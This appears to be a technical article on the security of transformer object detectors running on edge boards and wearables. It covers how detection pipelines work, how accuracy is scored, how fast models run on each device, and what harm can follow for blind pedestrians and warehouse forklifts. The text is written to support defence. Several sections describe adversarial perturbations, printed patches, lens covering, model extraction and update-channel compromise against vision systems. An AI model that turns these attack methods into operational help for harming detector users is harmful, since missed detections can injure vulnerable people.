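# Securing transformer object detectors that run on edge devices and wearables

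## How an on-device detection pipeline works and how it can be attacked

An object detector finds the objects in an image and names them. For each object, it outputs a rectangle (the bounding box), a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cameras, robots, vehicles and wearable aids increasingly use edge computing, which means they run their detectors on the device itself instead of sending video to a data centre. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) gives the usual reasons: responses are fast and predictable, the device works without a network, there is no bandwidth bill for continuous video, and images never leave the device. Some of these detectors are now transformers, a type of neural network that is built around an operation called attention and first became standard in language processing.

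An attacker may want such a detector to miss an object, report one that is not there, or answer too late. The points where the attacker can intervene depend on how the device processes a frame between capturing it and giving the user a result.

### One frame, from lens to warning

Suppose a camera on a blind pedestrian's chest films an approaching cyclist. The image sensor records a mosaic in which each pixel measures only one colour. An image signal processor fills in the missing colours, corrects the exposure and white balance, and reduces noise. Software then shrinks the picture to the detector's input size, often 640 by 640 pixels. A frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to a third of its width, so a cyclist 90 pixels tall in the original is only 30 pixels tall in the resized image.

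The detector turns this small picture into boxes, classes and scores. A confidence threshold, say 0.5, removes the low-scoring boxes. A tracker links the remaining boxes to those of earlier frames, so that ten detections of the same cyclist are not counted as ten cyclists. A rule then converts the track into an action, here a spoken warning or a vibration. The whole chain, from sensor to action, is the detection pipeline.

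The pipeline's stages run on different processors. *TrackFlood* (2026), a paper on attacks that slow the pipeline down, runs the detector on the graphics processor (GPU) of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful embedded board, and all later stages on the board's Arm CPU. The CPU filters detections by confidence, compensates for camera motion, predicts where each object should have moved, compares appearances, and assigns new boxes to existing tracks.

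A tracker also changes what counts as a successful attack. Many trackers keep tracking an object through a few missed frames and ignore a box that appears in only one frame. Fooling the detector in a single frame may therefore have no effect, so an attacker usually has to sustain the error across frames.

### Scoring a detector

The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. A box is correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. Evaluators measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

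Take an image with three bicycles, for which the detector reports four "bicycle" boxes. In order of confidence they are 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (false), 0.60 (correct) and 0.30 (false). If the evaluator accepts only the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. With the first three boxes, both are 2/3. The third bicycle never turns up, so recall stops there. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

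$$\text{AP} = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

If the same detector has an AP of 0.80 for cars, its mean AP (mAP) over the two classes is 0.68. On COCO, the usual benchmark of everyday photographs, evaluators repeat the calculation at IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and average the results, so poorly fitting boxes lower the score. If the second correct bicycle box has an IoU of 0.6, it counts at 0.50 but not at 0.75, where the AP for bicycles drops to 0.33. Papers often call the COCO average simply "AP" and the more lenient score at 0.50 "mAP50".

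AP depends on the ranking of the boxes, not on their confidence scores, so it can stay the same even when an attack stops the device from reporting objects. If an attack halves every confidence score in the example, the ranking and the AP don't change. But the highest score falls to 0.475, so a pipeline with a threshold of 0.5, which used to report three boxes, reports none. Tests of an attack or a defence therefore need to measure the miss rate at the threshold the device uses, as well as mAP.

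### Inside a transformer detector

A transformer detector uses attention and a fixed set of queries to output boxes and classes directly. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first influential one, DETR ("detection transformer").

DETR first passes an image through its backbone, a convolutional network that slides small learned filters over the picture. The backbone outputs a coarse grid of features with 1/32 of the image's width and height. A 640 by 640 pixel image produces a 20 by 20 grid, and each of the 400 cells holds 2,048 numbers that describe its part of the scene.

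The encoder compresses these descriptions, lines the cells up in a sequence and adds a code for each cell's position. Then it applies self-attention. For every cell, the network computes how relevant each other cell is, turns these relevances into weights that sum to one, and updates the cell with the weighted sum of the others' contents. In matrix form this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

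where Q, K and V are three learned projections of the features and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Information can thus travel across the whole image in one step. When Carion and colleagues removed the encoder, accuracy fell by 3.9 points of AP, and by 6.0 points on large objects.

The decoder holds the queries, which are output slots for one box and its class scores each. DETR has 100 of them. Each query starts as a learned vector. In every decoder layer, the queries use attention to exchange information with one another and collect information from the image. Finally, a small network converts each query into a box and a class. On most images, most queries output the class "no object". The number of queries is effectively an upper limit on how many objects the model can detect at once, according to *MDETR* (2021), which extends DETR to text descriptions. DETR's 100 slots were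 enough for COCO, where images contain seven objects on average and training images contain at most 63.

Older detectors work differently. Those of the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once", the most widely used convolutional detectors) typically output thousands of overlapping candidates, and a separate step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the duplicates: of any two boxes that overlap too much, it keeps the one with the higher score. DETR learns not to produce duplicates in the first place, and it learns this through the way training assigns blame. For each training image an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing σ between true objects and predictions that has the lowest total cost:

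$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\big(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

Here N is the number of queries, and y is the list of true objects, padded with "no object" entries to length N. The cost of pairing a real object with a prediction decreases with the predicted probability of the correct class and increases with the box error. If two queries both detect the same dog, one slightly better than the other, the matching assigns the dog to the better one, and training pushes the other towards "no object", however good its box was.

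Carion and colleagues tested whether their detector still needed NMS by applying it after each decoder layer. NMS helped after the first layer, where the queries had not yet exchanged enough information to avoid duplicates. After the last layers, it slightly lowered accuracy because it deleted correct boxes.

This design has no NMS step for an attacker to flood with candidate boxes. It may, however, allow a different attack. Attention links every part of the image to every other, so a pattern in one corner can in principle alter boxes far away.

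### How the design became fast enough

The original DETR reached 42.0 AP on COCO at 28 frames per second (FPS), about as fast as the convolutional Faster R-CNN that Carion and colleagues compared it with. DETR scored much higher on large objects (61.1 AP against 53.4) but clearly lower on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). Small objects need finer feature grids, but the computation that attention requires grows with the square of the number of grid cells.

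*DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) reduced that computation with RT-DETR, a real-time version of DETR. RT-DETR takes three feature grids from the backbone, which have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 cells for a 640 by 640 pixel input and the usual reductions by 8, 16 and 32. Full self-attention over all 8,400 cells would compare about 70 million pairs. RT-DETR applies attention only to the coarsest grid, which requires 160,000 comparisons, and merges the three grids with convolutions that need little computation. In the paper's comparison, this restriction made the test model 35% faster and 0.4 points more accurate than applying attention within each grid.

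The second change is where the queries come from. *NMS Strikes Back (2022)* notes that DETR's original queries are the same for every image and that queries drawn from the image work better. RT-DETR uses the most promising encoder features as starting points, usually 300 of them. Earlier selection schemes ranked features by class score alone and could pick ones with poor boxes, so Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for disagreement between class score and box quality. With a mid-sized backbone, ResNet-50 (R50), RT-DETR reached 53.1 AP at 108 FPS on an NVIDIA T4, a server GPU. Users can also drop decoder layers to gain speed without retraining.

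The same paper measured how much time NMS adds to competing detectors. On the T4, lowering YOLOv8's confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 raised accuracy from 51.2 to 52.9 AP, but it also raised the running time of the main NMS routine from 1.06 to 2.36 milliseconds because more boxes passed the threshold and had to be compared. The number of boxes also depends on what the camera sees, so an attacker could mount a latency attack, using an input that makes the pipeline slow instead of wrong.

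Later models mostly refine the training. *RT-DETRv3* (2024) gives the network more positive examples to learn from. *D-FINE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) predicts a probability distribution over possible shifts of each box edge instead of a single number, and each decoder layer corrects the previous layer's distribution. The edge's final position is its initial position plus the weighted average of the shifts, scaled to the size of the box. During training, the last layer's distributions also serve as targets for the earlier layers, which adds no computation once the model is in use. The accuracy gained this way let Peng and colleagues slim down the most computationally heavy modules, and their large model reached 54.0 AP at 124 FPS on the T4. *RF-DETR* (2025) added neural architecture search, which automatically searches many network designs for good compromises between speed and accuracy.

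All of these speeds were measured on a server GPU. Even *RiO-DETR* (2026), a real-time DETR for tilted boxes, reports its latency on a T4 and times only the model's execution, with the data already in GPU memory. Such figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how fast a model will run on a battery-powered board.

### What runs on which device

**Jetson-class boards** are small computers with a built-in GPU and are well suited to running transformer detectors at the edge. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured RT-DETR on a Jetson Orin Nano, one of the smaller current boards. The R50 version ran at 40 FPS and the lighter R18 version at 81. YOLOv8-S ran at 189 FPS on the same board, though timings of the network alone normally exclude the NMS that YOLOv8 needs afterwards. YOLOv10-S, which needs no NMS, ran at 173 FPS, so RT-DETR-R18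 is roughly half as fast as a small convolutional model.

Transformer detectors are not always slower than YOLO models. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) compared RT-DETR and YOLO detectors on three Jetson boards. The medium-sized RT-DETRv2 matched YOLOv12m at close to 80% mAP50 with substantially lower latency. Most models took 10 to 20 milliseconds per frame on the AGX Orin and roughly 25 to 80 on the Orin Nano.

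Software matters as much as the choice of board. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) tested one fruit detector on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. In PyTorch, the framework in which researchers train models, a frame took about 29 milliseconds. Compiling the model with TensorRT, NVIDIA's optimiser, cut this to 12, and switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers (FP32 to FP16) cut it to 6. Quantising to 8-bit integers (INT8) brought almost no further speed, and it can reduce accuracy. The exported, compiled and often quantised model is called the deployed engine, and it is not numerically identical to the model the developers trained.

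Google's Coral and the Hailo-8 are accelerator chips specialised for neural networks, and a small host computer can drive them. They are very fast on the convolutional models they suit. Le and colleagues, who collected results from vendors and independent testers, list YOLOv8n (the smallest YOLOv8) at 1,036 FPS on a Hailo-8 in a desktop computer, but at 13 FPS on a Raspberry Pi 5 with the same chip. They attribute such gaps to data transfer and work on the host processor, which is a good reason to distrust any speed that covers the chip alone. These chips are less well suited to attention. Le and colleagues warn that older hardware, such as the Coral and the first Jetson Nano, runs short of memory bandwidth or has to run unsupported operations on the slow host processor.

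A recent phone can run a transformer backbone comfortably. Le and colleagues cite an inference time of about 1.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 12 for the lightest EfficientFormer, a network designed for phones. But that model classifies whole images, typically at 224 by 224 pixels. A detector at 640 by 640 processes about eight times as many pixels and adds an encoder and decoder, so the figure shows that phones support attention well but gives little information about a detector's frame rate.

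**Glasses and other wearables.** Glasses have almost no room for a battery or for shedding heat, so a common solution is to keep the camera and speaker on the frame and run the detector on the wearer's phone. The wireless link between them adds delay and gives an attacker one more place to interfere. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in navigation aids for blind people from cloud-dependent detectors to models that run on the wearable or the phone. Few of these aids are finished products. An earlier review cited in the paper found none of 75 systems at the maturity levels of a proven, operational technology.

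**Microcontrollers**, the chips in cheap sensors and simple wearables, are too small for a standard transformer detector. The STM32F746, a typical example, has 320 kilobytes of working memory. A single matrix of attention weights over 400 cells, at one byte per weight, would fill half of it. Even MobileNetV2, a convolutional network designed for phones, needs 1.7 megabytes in 8-bit form. A YOLO model does fit when cut to a fraction of its original depth and width, and the last two rows of the table show the results.

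| Hardware | Detector | Speed | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | RT-DETR R50 (transformer) | 40 FPS | 53.1 AP on COCO, from the T4 tests | *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*; Zhao and colleagues |
| Hailo-8 in a desktop computer | YOLOv8s | 491 FPS | 44.0 AP on COCO | Le and colleagues |
| Hailo-8 on a Raspberry Pi 5 | YOLOv8s | 7 FPS | 40.0 AP on COCO | Le and colleagues |
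| Coral USB | SSDLite-MobileDet | 110 FPS | 32.9 AP on COCO | Le and colleagues |
| Microcontroller (Cortex-M7, 480 MHz) | reduced YOLOv7, 224 × 224 pixels | 1.3 seconds per frame | 35% mAP50 on Pascal VOC, an easier benchmark | Le and colleagues |
| The same microcontroller | reduced YOLOv6, 128 × 128 pixels | 0.1 seconds per frame | 8% mAP50 on Pascal VOC | Le and colleagues |

A detector that scores 8% can wake a larger system, but it is too unreliable for finding cyclists. A newer class of chip, such as the STM32N6, falls between microcontrollers and Jetson boards. These chips have a small neural accelerator beside the processor and a power budget of tens of milliwatts. The accelerators are designed around convolutions, and each requires its manufacturer's conversion tools.

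Published accuracy and speed figures for edge devices need checking before use. The survey lists accuracies of 16, 25 and 32% for the three smallest YOLOv8 models on Jetson boards at 640 by 640 pixels. These are far below the Hailo results for the same models and identical to the survey's Coral results at 320 by 320, which suggests a difference in set-up or an error in the data. *TinyDETR-Pose* (Kühn, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5 milliseconds per frame on a "Jetson Nano" for a transformer that detects objects and estimates their orientation. The same model took 7 milliseconds in PyTorch on an RTX 4090, one of the fastest desktop cards, and the survey lists 104 milliseconds for YOLOv8n on a Jetson Nano, although YOLOv8n needs far less computation. Compilation does not explain so large a difference, so the paper most likely names the wrong board or the wrong machine.

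### Attacks as optimisation problems

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker has optimised to make the model fail. Write x for the image with pixel values between 0 and 1, y for the correct boxes and classes, f for the detector, and L for a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_{\infty} \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

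The expression ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour channel of any pixel, and ε is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 allows each red, green or blue value to move by at most eight of its 255 steps, which people seldom notice. The attack keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss that training reduced. The usual procedure computes whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss, moves every value a small step in that direction, clips any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this perhaps ten or a hundred times.

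The attacker's loss function determines the kind of failure. To hide a cyclist from a transformer detector, the attacker raises the "no object" probability for the query that currently detects the cyclist and for other queries that could detect the cyclist instead. Lowering that probability on empty road produces phantom objects. To slow the pipeline, the attacker uses a loss that rewards many confident boxes, which can overload the tracker even without NMS.

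Pixel-level perturbations of this kind cover the whole image and are specific to one frame. An attacker normally needs access to the data between the sensor and the detector to insert them. They are also slow to compute. At 30 FPS a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, whereas ten optimisation steps against RT-DETR R50 on an Orin Nano would take at least 250 milliseconds, even without counting the time to compute gradients.

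To avoid computing a new perturbation for each frame, an attacker can use a universal perturbation, a single δ computed in advance and added to every frame. The attacker chooses δ to raise the average loss over many images, under the same budget. It is generally weaker against any given frame than a perturbation made for that frame.

An adversarial patch swaps one constraint for another. It may change its pixels without limit, but only inside one region:

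$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

The mask m is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, p is the pattern, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Because a patch need not be invisible, an attacker can print it or show it on a screen and needs no access to the device. But the pattern must still work despite changes in distance, viewing angle and lighting, and after the image signal processor and resizing step have altered the image. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern using the loss averaged over many random versions of these conditions.

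An attack depends as much on what the attacker knows as on what the attacker can change. A white-box attack uses the model's weights to compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, and either probes the device with many inputs and watches the outputs, or builds the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. The distinction isn't sharp in practice, because developers often start from publicly available weights, so an outsider may have a model closely related to the target. A tester who computes gradients on the trained model and then attacks the deployed engine also relies on transfer, since compilation and quantisation have changed the values the model computes.

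### What changes at the edge

A company controls the machine when its detector runs in a data centre, but a camera or wearable is in the hands of a customer, who may be an attacker or may lose the device to one. An attacker who has the device can open the case, study the detector's responses for as long as they like and try to copy the stored model. Copying the model would turn a black-box attack into a white-box one.

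Defences also have to run on the same small computer as the detector. On the Orin Nano, RT-DETR R50 takes 25 of the 33 milliseconds available per frame at 30 FPS. Any image processing and tracking that cannot overlap with the detector must fit in the remaining eight. Running the model twice and comparing the outputs is an ordinary defence on a server, but here it would halve the frame rate.

Fixes reach devices slowly. A developer who retrains a model to resist a new attack must convert, quantise and compile it again for each type of chip because, as Le and colleagues note, no common format works equally well on Jetson, Coral and Hailo hardware. The developer must then test each version, and the devices have to come online to receive it, which some never do.

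Often, too, nobody is checking the detector's output. A driver may notice that the car has missed a pedestrian, but a blind wearer cannot compare the warnings with the scene. Zandi and colleagues observe that a white cane probes only the ground, leaving its user exposed to low-hanging signs and other obstacles at head height. A camera would be most useful for detecting these obstacles, and if an attack hides one, the wearer may learn of the failure only on impact.

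## Working out the harms and the attackers

A detector error in one frame leads to injury only if it gets past the confidence threshold and the tracker, leaves someone without a timely warning, and coincides with a real hazard that nothing else averts. A security engineer has to trace this path for a particular device to decide which errors matter.

Two example devices are a pair of glasses that warns a blind pedestrian of obstacles and a fixed camera above a warehouse crossing that slows a forklift when a person enters a marked zone.

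### What the devices are supposed to prevent

Most wearable detectors identify obstacles and roughly locate them. In the systems that Zandi and colleagues reviewed, software typically works out whether an object is to the left, ahead or to the right, estimates its distance, and alerts the wearer by speech or vibration. Some systems also recognise bank notes, faces, or changes in the walking surface such as holes and puddles.

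The survey lists only one aid with a DETR-style detector. Ikram and colleagues (2025) paired a small camera with a phone app and converted DETR to TensorFlow Lite, a format for running models on phones, where it took 40 milliseconds per frame. The survey reports 98% classification precision over eighty obstacle categories and a confidence score of 99%, but neither figure measures how many obstacles the detector missed. COCO, the usual training set, also has no classes for kerbs, drop-offs or obstructions at head height.

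Obstacles at head height regularly injure people. In 2009, Manduchi and Kurniawan surveyed 307 blind and legally blind people for *Watch Your Head, Mind Your Step*. At least once a month, 13% had head-level accidents, most often with tree branches, and 7% fell while walking. Medical consequences followed 23% of the head-level accidents and 36% of the falls. Most respondents were experienced, fairly young travellers, so these rates may not hold for blind people in general.

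The harm from a missed obstacle depends on whether the wearer also uses a cane. *Blindness and the Reliability of Downwards Sensors to Avoid Obstacles* tested the EyeCane, an electronic obstacle sensor, as a replacement for the white cane. Participants avoided large, high obstacles well but detected steps, kerbs and holes inconsistently. A wearer with a cane will usually find a kerb that the glasses miss, but not an overhanging branch. Missing a vehicle is more serious. In the interviews for *Vision-related quality of life in adults with severe peripheral vision loss*, several participants reported serious injuries from being hit by cars.

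Forklifts are dangerous even when people nearby can watch for them. The National Safety Council counts 84 work-related forklift deaths in the United States in 2024. A person-detecting camera could prevent only some of these. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Injuries, Illnesses, and Fatalities Involving Forklifts* (2019) breaks down 74 deaths from 2017, of which 22 (about 30%) were classified as pedestrian incidents or as people struck by a powered vehicle. Many of the others involved falls or falling loads.

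### Six failures and their consequences

The same detector error can have quite different consequences on the two devices.

| Failure | Glasses for a blind pedestrian | Camera that slows a forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The wearer walks into a sign or steps in front of a bicycle | The truck crosses at full speed and may hit the person |
| Phantom object | The wearer stops or swerves for nothing, perhaps towards traffic, and learns to ignore warnings | The truck brakes for nothing and may drop its load; staff may switch the system off |
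| Wrong class | The glasses announce a bench instead of a car, so the wearer steps around it instead of waiting | A crouching worker counts as a pallet, and the truck keeps its speed |
| Wrong position | The warning gives the wrong side or too great a distance | The system places the person outside the zone, and the truck keeps its speed |
| Late answer | The warning comes at the moment of impact | The truck starts braking too close to the person |
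| Silent stop | The wearer takes silence to mean a clear path | The driver takes the missing signal to mean an empty crossing |

Position errors are easy to overlook because they may hardly affect the accuracy score. Zandi and colleagues describe a common way to estimate an object's distance Z from the height of its box:

$$Z = \frac{H \cdot f}{h}$$

The estimated distance is fH/h, where f is the focal length in pixels, H is the assumed real height of the object and h is the height of the box in pixels. For a person 1.7 metres tall, a focal length of 600 pixels and a box 340 pixels high, the estimate is 3 metres. If an attack cuts the box to 200 pixels high without changing its width or moving it off the person, the estimate rises to 5.1 metres. The overlap (IoU) with the true box is still 0.59, so a test with a threshold of 0.50 counts the detection as correct.

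The harm a late detection can cause depends on speed. A forklift moving at 3 metres per second travels 30 centimetres during a 100-millisecond delay. In the same time, someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 12 centimetres, and an oncoming cyclist perhaps half a metre. One smart cane in the survey took 4.82 seconds to classify an obstacle. At that walking speed, its user would have moved almost six metres before getting the result.

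A detector that stops silently is particularly dangerous because it reports nothing, just as a working one would on an empty street. An engineer can set the forklift to slow down when the camera stops sending messages. The glasses have no equally safe default, since their wearer may be halfway across a road. Zandi and colleagues found no study that guarantees how such an aid behaves when it fails.

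### From missed frames to missed warnings

Suppose the glasses issue a warning only after detecting an obstacle in at least 3 of 5 consecutive frames. Let p be the probability of detection in each frame, and assume for now that the frames are independent. The warning fails if the detector finds the obstacle no more than twice:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

At p = 0.9, the three terms are 0.00001, 0.00045 and 0.0081, and the warning fails 0.9% of the time. If an attack lowers p to 0.3, the terms are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, and it fails 84% of the time. The rule handles occasional misses very well, but it raises the failure rate once the detector misses more than half the time. At p = 0.3, a warning based on a single frame would fail only 70% of the time.

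Even without an attacker, a moderate drop in detection accuracy can make failures much more common. *A Computer Vision and Depth Sensor-Powered Smart Cane for Real-Time Obstacle Detection* (Chandra, Sharma and Khilnani, 2025) reports tests of a cane with an RT-DETRv3 detector in four settings, with detection accuracy of 93.2% on residential pavements and 81.5% on stairs and ramps. If these were independent per-frame rates, the 3-of-5 rule would fail 0.3% of the time on pavements and 4.7% on stairs and ramps. The paper gives inference times of 50 to 70 milliseconds in the abstract but 130 to 160 in the results, so its figures are best treated as rough.

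Results from successive frames are not independent, however, especially under a persistent attack. A printed pattern stays in view from one frame to the next. At 30 FPS, successive frames show almost the same scene, so the model computes almost the same answer. An attacker may also optimise the pattern over many distances and angles to try to make it work during the whole approach.

An approach that lasts two seconds gives the detector 60 frames, or 12 separate groups of five. If each frame independently has a 30% chance of detection (p = 0.3), the probability that all 12 groups fail is 0.837^12, or about 12%. Overlapping groups would give the detector more chances, so most people would eventually get a warning. But the detection rate could also be 30% because the pattern hides the obstacle completely in 70% of approaches and has no effect in the others. In that case, 70% of approaches would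 end without a warning, however many frames the detector processed.

Published attack results rarely show which of these cases applies. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) observes that most established work on adversarial examples concerns single inferences, whereas its own attacks target a system's behaviour over time.

Ordinary failures also cluster. Suppose a detector finds everything in daylight and nothing in dark corridors, where a tenth of encounters take place. Its average detection rate is 90%, but it misses 10% of warnings, not 0.9%. A tester should therefore count whole encounters and record for each obstacle whether the warning came early enough to act on.

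Such tests need many encounters. Chandra and colleagues report no missed high-risk obstacle in 48 user trials. Even if every trial included such an obstacle, the true miss rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence.

We can roughly estimate injuries for a hypothetical wearer who would hit an obstacle at head height once a month without the glasses, and who avoids every obstacle the glasses announce. If warnings fail 0.9% of the time, the wearer has about one collision in ten years. If they fail 84% of the time, the wearer has about ten a year. If 23% of collisions have medical consequences, as in Manduchi and Kurniawan's survey, those ten would cause two or three injuries a year.

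The real number could be higher. After an accident, 43% of respondents changed how they walked, and most of them said they now walked more slowly and raised their arms to protect their heads. Wearers who trust their glasses may give up these precautions, and an attack could then leave them worse off than with no device.

### Who can reach the detector

Attackers differ mainly in which part of the pipeline they can reach. The costs below are estimates based on the access and equipment each attack requires.

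| Point of entry | Possible attacker | Knowledge needed | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Passer-by, warehouse worker, visitor | None for hiding behind a box; a similar model for an optimised pattern | Days of expert work to design a pattern, a few dollars to print it | Hides or invents objects in view of the pattern |
| Lens | Anyone within reach of the camera, or with a bright light | None | Seconds, and a sticker or a smear of grease | Blinds or distorts every frame |
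| Data path | Malicious app on the phone, intruder on the warehouse network | The message format; for small pixel changes, also the model or a similar one | A skilled break-in, then little per frame | Replaces, alters or delays frames and results |
| Stored model | Thief, repairer, someone who borrows the device | The file format; for precise changes, the model's structure | Access to each device | Plants an error that survives restarts |
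| Update channel | Intruder at the manufacturer or a supplier | How the company builds and signs its software | High, probably weeks or months | Changes every device that installs the update |

Attackers' motives differ between the two devices. A stalker or a prankster might target a particular blind person. In the warehouse, the most likely attacker is perhaps an employee who loses time whenever the camera slows a truck, and who needs only tape to cover the lens. Some attackers may not intend harm. Zandi and colleagues cite a survey in which bystanders were least willing to let smart glasses capture their expressions, gestures and activities. A bystander who wears an anti-surveillance pattern for that reason might also go undetected by a blind pedestrian's glasses.

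In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI models in phone apps, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who control the model's input, the model file, or the running process. They consider controlling the input less practical because users normally choose what their phone processes. In their view, attacks on the model file are often more practical because every customer receives a copy, while attacks on the running process are practical mainly on the attacker's own device.

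That ranking does not apply to cameras in public places. The wearer of the glasses chooses where to look but cannot control what strangers put there. An attacker who alters the model on their own phone endangers nobody else unless they get the altered file onto the victim's device.

A combined attack is more plausible. The attacker buys the same product, extracts its model, uses the model to design a pattern, and places the pattern where the victim walks. If the developers started from a public model, the attacker may not need to extract anything. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that fooled 38 of 53 Android apps by exploiting their models' similarity to the public ones they were adapted from. That attack supplied the altered input directly, so the result is little help in estimating how often a printed pattern would work on the street.

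### Evasion outside the laboratory

In some of the clearest cases of deliberate exploitation of deployed perception systems, the people responsible used no machine learning. In July 2023, members of the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The protesters weren't trying to injure anyone, but they showed that outsiders can disable a vehicle by triggering its normal safety behaviour.

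Researchers have also fooled commercial products with simple materials. In 2020, a team at the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate. The test showed that the product was vulnerable, but it gave no evidence that criminals were using the method.

Optimised attacks can work on production systems too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one that changes only a few bytes of a file. A file is far easier to attack than a street scene, though, because the attacker controls every byte and doesn't have to account for the camera, lighting or viewing angle.

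None of this shows how often attackers target detectors in glasses or warehouses. Victims often would not know they had been attacked, since a blind pedestrian who walks into a sign cannot see the pattern stuck to it. A device that stores no images also leaves investigators little to examine. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

### Ordinary failures or attacks first?

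Practitioners disagree about how much effort deliberate attacks deserve. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites two works whose titles reflect this disagreement: "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, and Microsoft's "Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think".

Ordinary failures are the place to start because they are already happening. One navigation belt in Zandi and colleagues' survey detected 98% of frontal obstacles but only 67% of drop-offs, with no attacker present. Only 5 of the 22 complete systems the survey compares were tested with people confirmed to be blind or have low vision. If a team's glasses miss stairs, fixing that is a better use of its budget than defending against adversarial patches.

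Attacks should be dealt with early because ordinary testing cannot reveal them. An attacker picks the time and place where failure does the most damage, and can repeat a successful attack on every device with the same model. Some protections, such as a secure update channel, are also hard to add after the devices have been sold. Zandi and colleagues found little security engineering in the field. Their notable exception is a smart cane that encrypts its radio link, though this does not stop an attacker from altering the scene in front of the device.

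The earlier calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Let a be the share of encounters in which an attack is under way. If warnings fail 84% of the time under attack and 0.9% otherwise, the two causes produce equally many missed warnings when

$$0.84\,a = 0.009\,(1-a), \qquad a \approx 1\%$$

Attacks seem unlikely to affect as many as 1% of a typical wearer's encounters, so reducing ordinary misses will usually prevent more injuries than stopping attacks. On stairs, where the ordinary failure rate was 4.7%, attacks would have to affect about 5% of encounters to matter as much as ordinary misses. The attack rate could exceed either figure for a stalking victim whose daily route has been tampered with, or in a warehouse where someone tapes over the lens every shift.

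*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* argues for studying attacks that cause a specific harm in a real system, and for judging defences by how much harder they make those attacks in practice. By that standard, the makers of the glasses should first fix missed stairs and branches, but they should also secure the update channel from the start, because a single break-in could affect every wearer. The warehouse should guard against covered lenses before optimised patterns, because covering a lens takes no skill and the people with a reason to do it work there.

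## Converting the detector for the device without breaking it

A manufacturer can make a detector miss many objects, even without an attacker, by converting the trained model badly for the device. Developers first export the model from PyTorch, usually to ONNX, a file format that lists a network's operations and weights independently of any framework. They then choose a number format, and choosing 8-bit integers causes most of these missed objects. Finally, a compiler such as TensorRT merges neighbouring operations, picks a kernel for each one (a routine written for that type of processor) and produces the engine that the device runs.

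### How 8-bit quantisation works

An 8-bit integer can take 256 values. Quantisation replaces a real number x with such an integer q, and x̂ is the value that q then represents:

$$q = \text{clip}\!\left(\text{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z,\; 0,\; 255\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q - z)$$

The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that represents zero. If a layer's values run from −1 to 4, the step is 5/255, or about 0.02, and the zero point is 51. A value of 0.33 becomes the integer 68, which represents 0.333. If one unusual image produces a value of 50, the range becomes about ten times as wide and the step grows to about 0.2. Then 0.33 becomes 0.4, and anything between −0.1 and 0.1 becomes zero.

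Many toolchains use symmetric quantisation, which fixes the zero point at 0 and uses signed integers. A layer's output j is then

$$y_j \approx s_x\, s_{w,j} \sum_i q_{x,i}\, q_{w,ij}$$

where x stands for the inputs and w for the weights. The sum contains only integers, so the processor can add it up exactly in 32 bits and multiply by the scales once at the end. Each output channel can have its own weight scale, because that scale is the same for every term in the sum. Separate scales for the input channels would differ from term to term, and the processor could not move them outside the sum. Toolchains therefore commonly quantise weights per channel but activations (the values that pass between layers) per tensor, with a single scale for the whole array.

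The weights are fixed, but the activations depend on the image, so developers estimate the activations' ranges by running perhaps a hundred typical images through the model. This step is called calibration. MinMax calibration uses the smallest and largest values as the range, while other methods ignore the most extreme values or average the range over many images. With MinMax, one extreme image can widen the range and make quantization coarser for all later frames, so the calibration images need the same protection from tampering as the training data.

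Post-training quantisation stops there. Quantisation-aware training continues to train the model while simulating the rounding, so that the weights can adapt to it.

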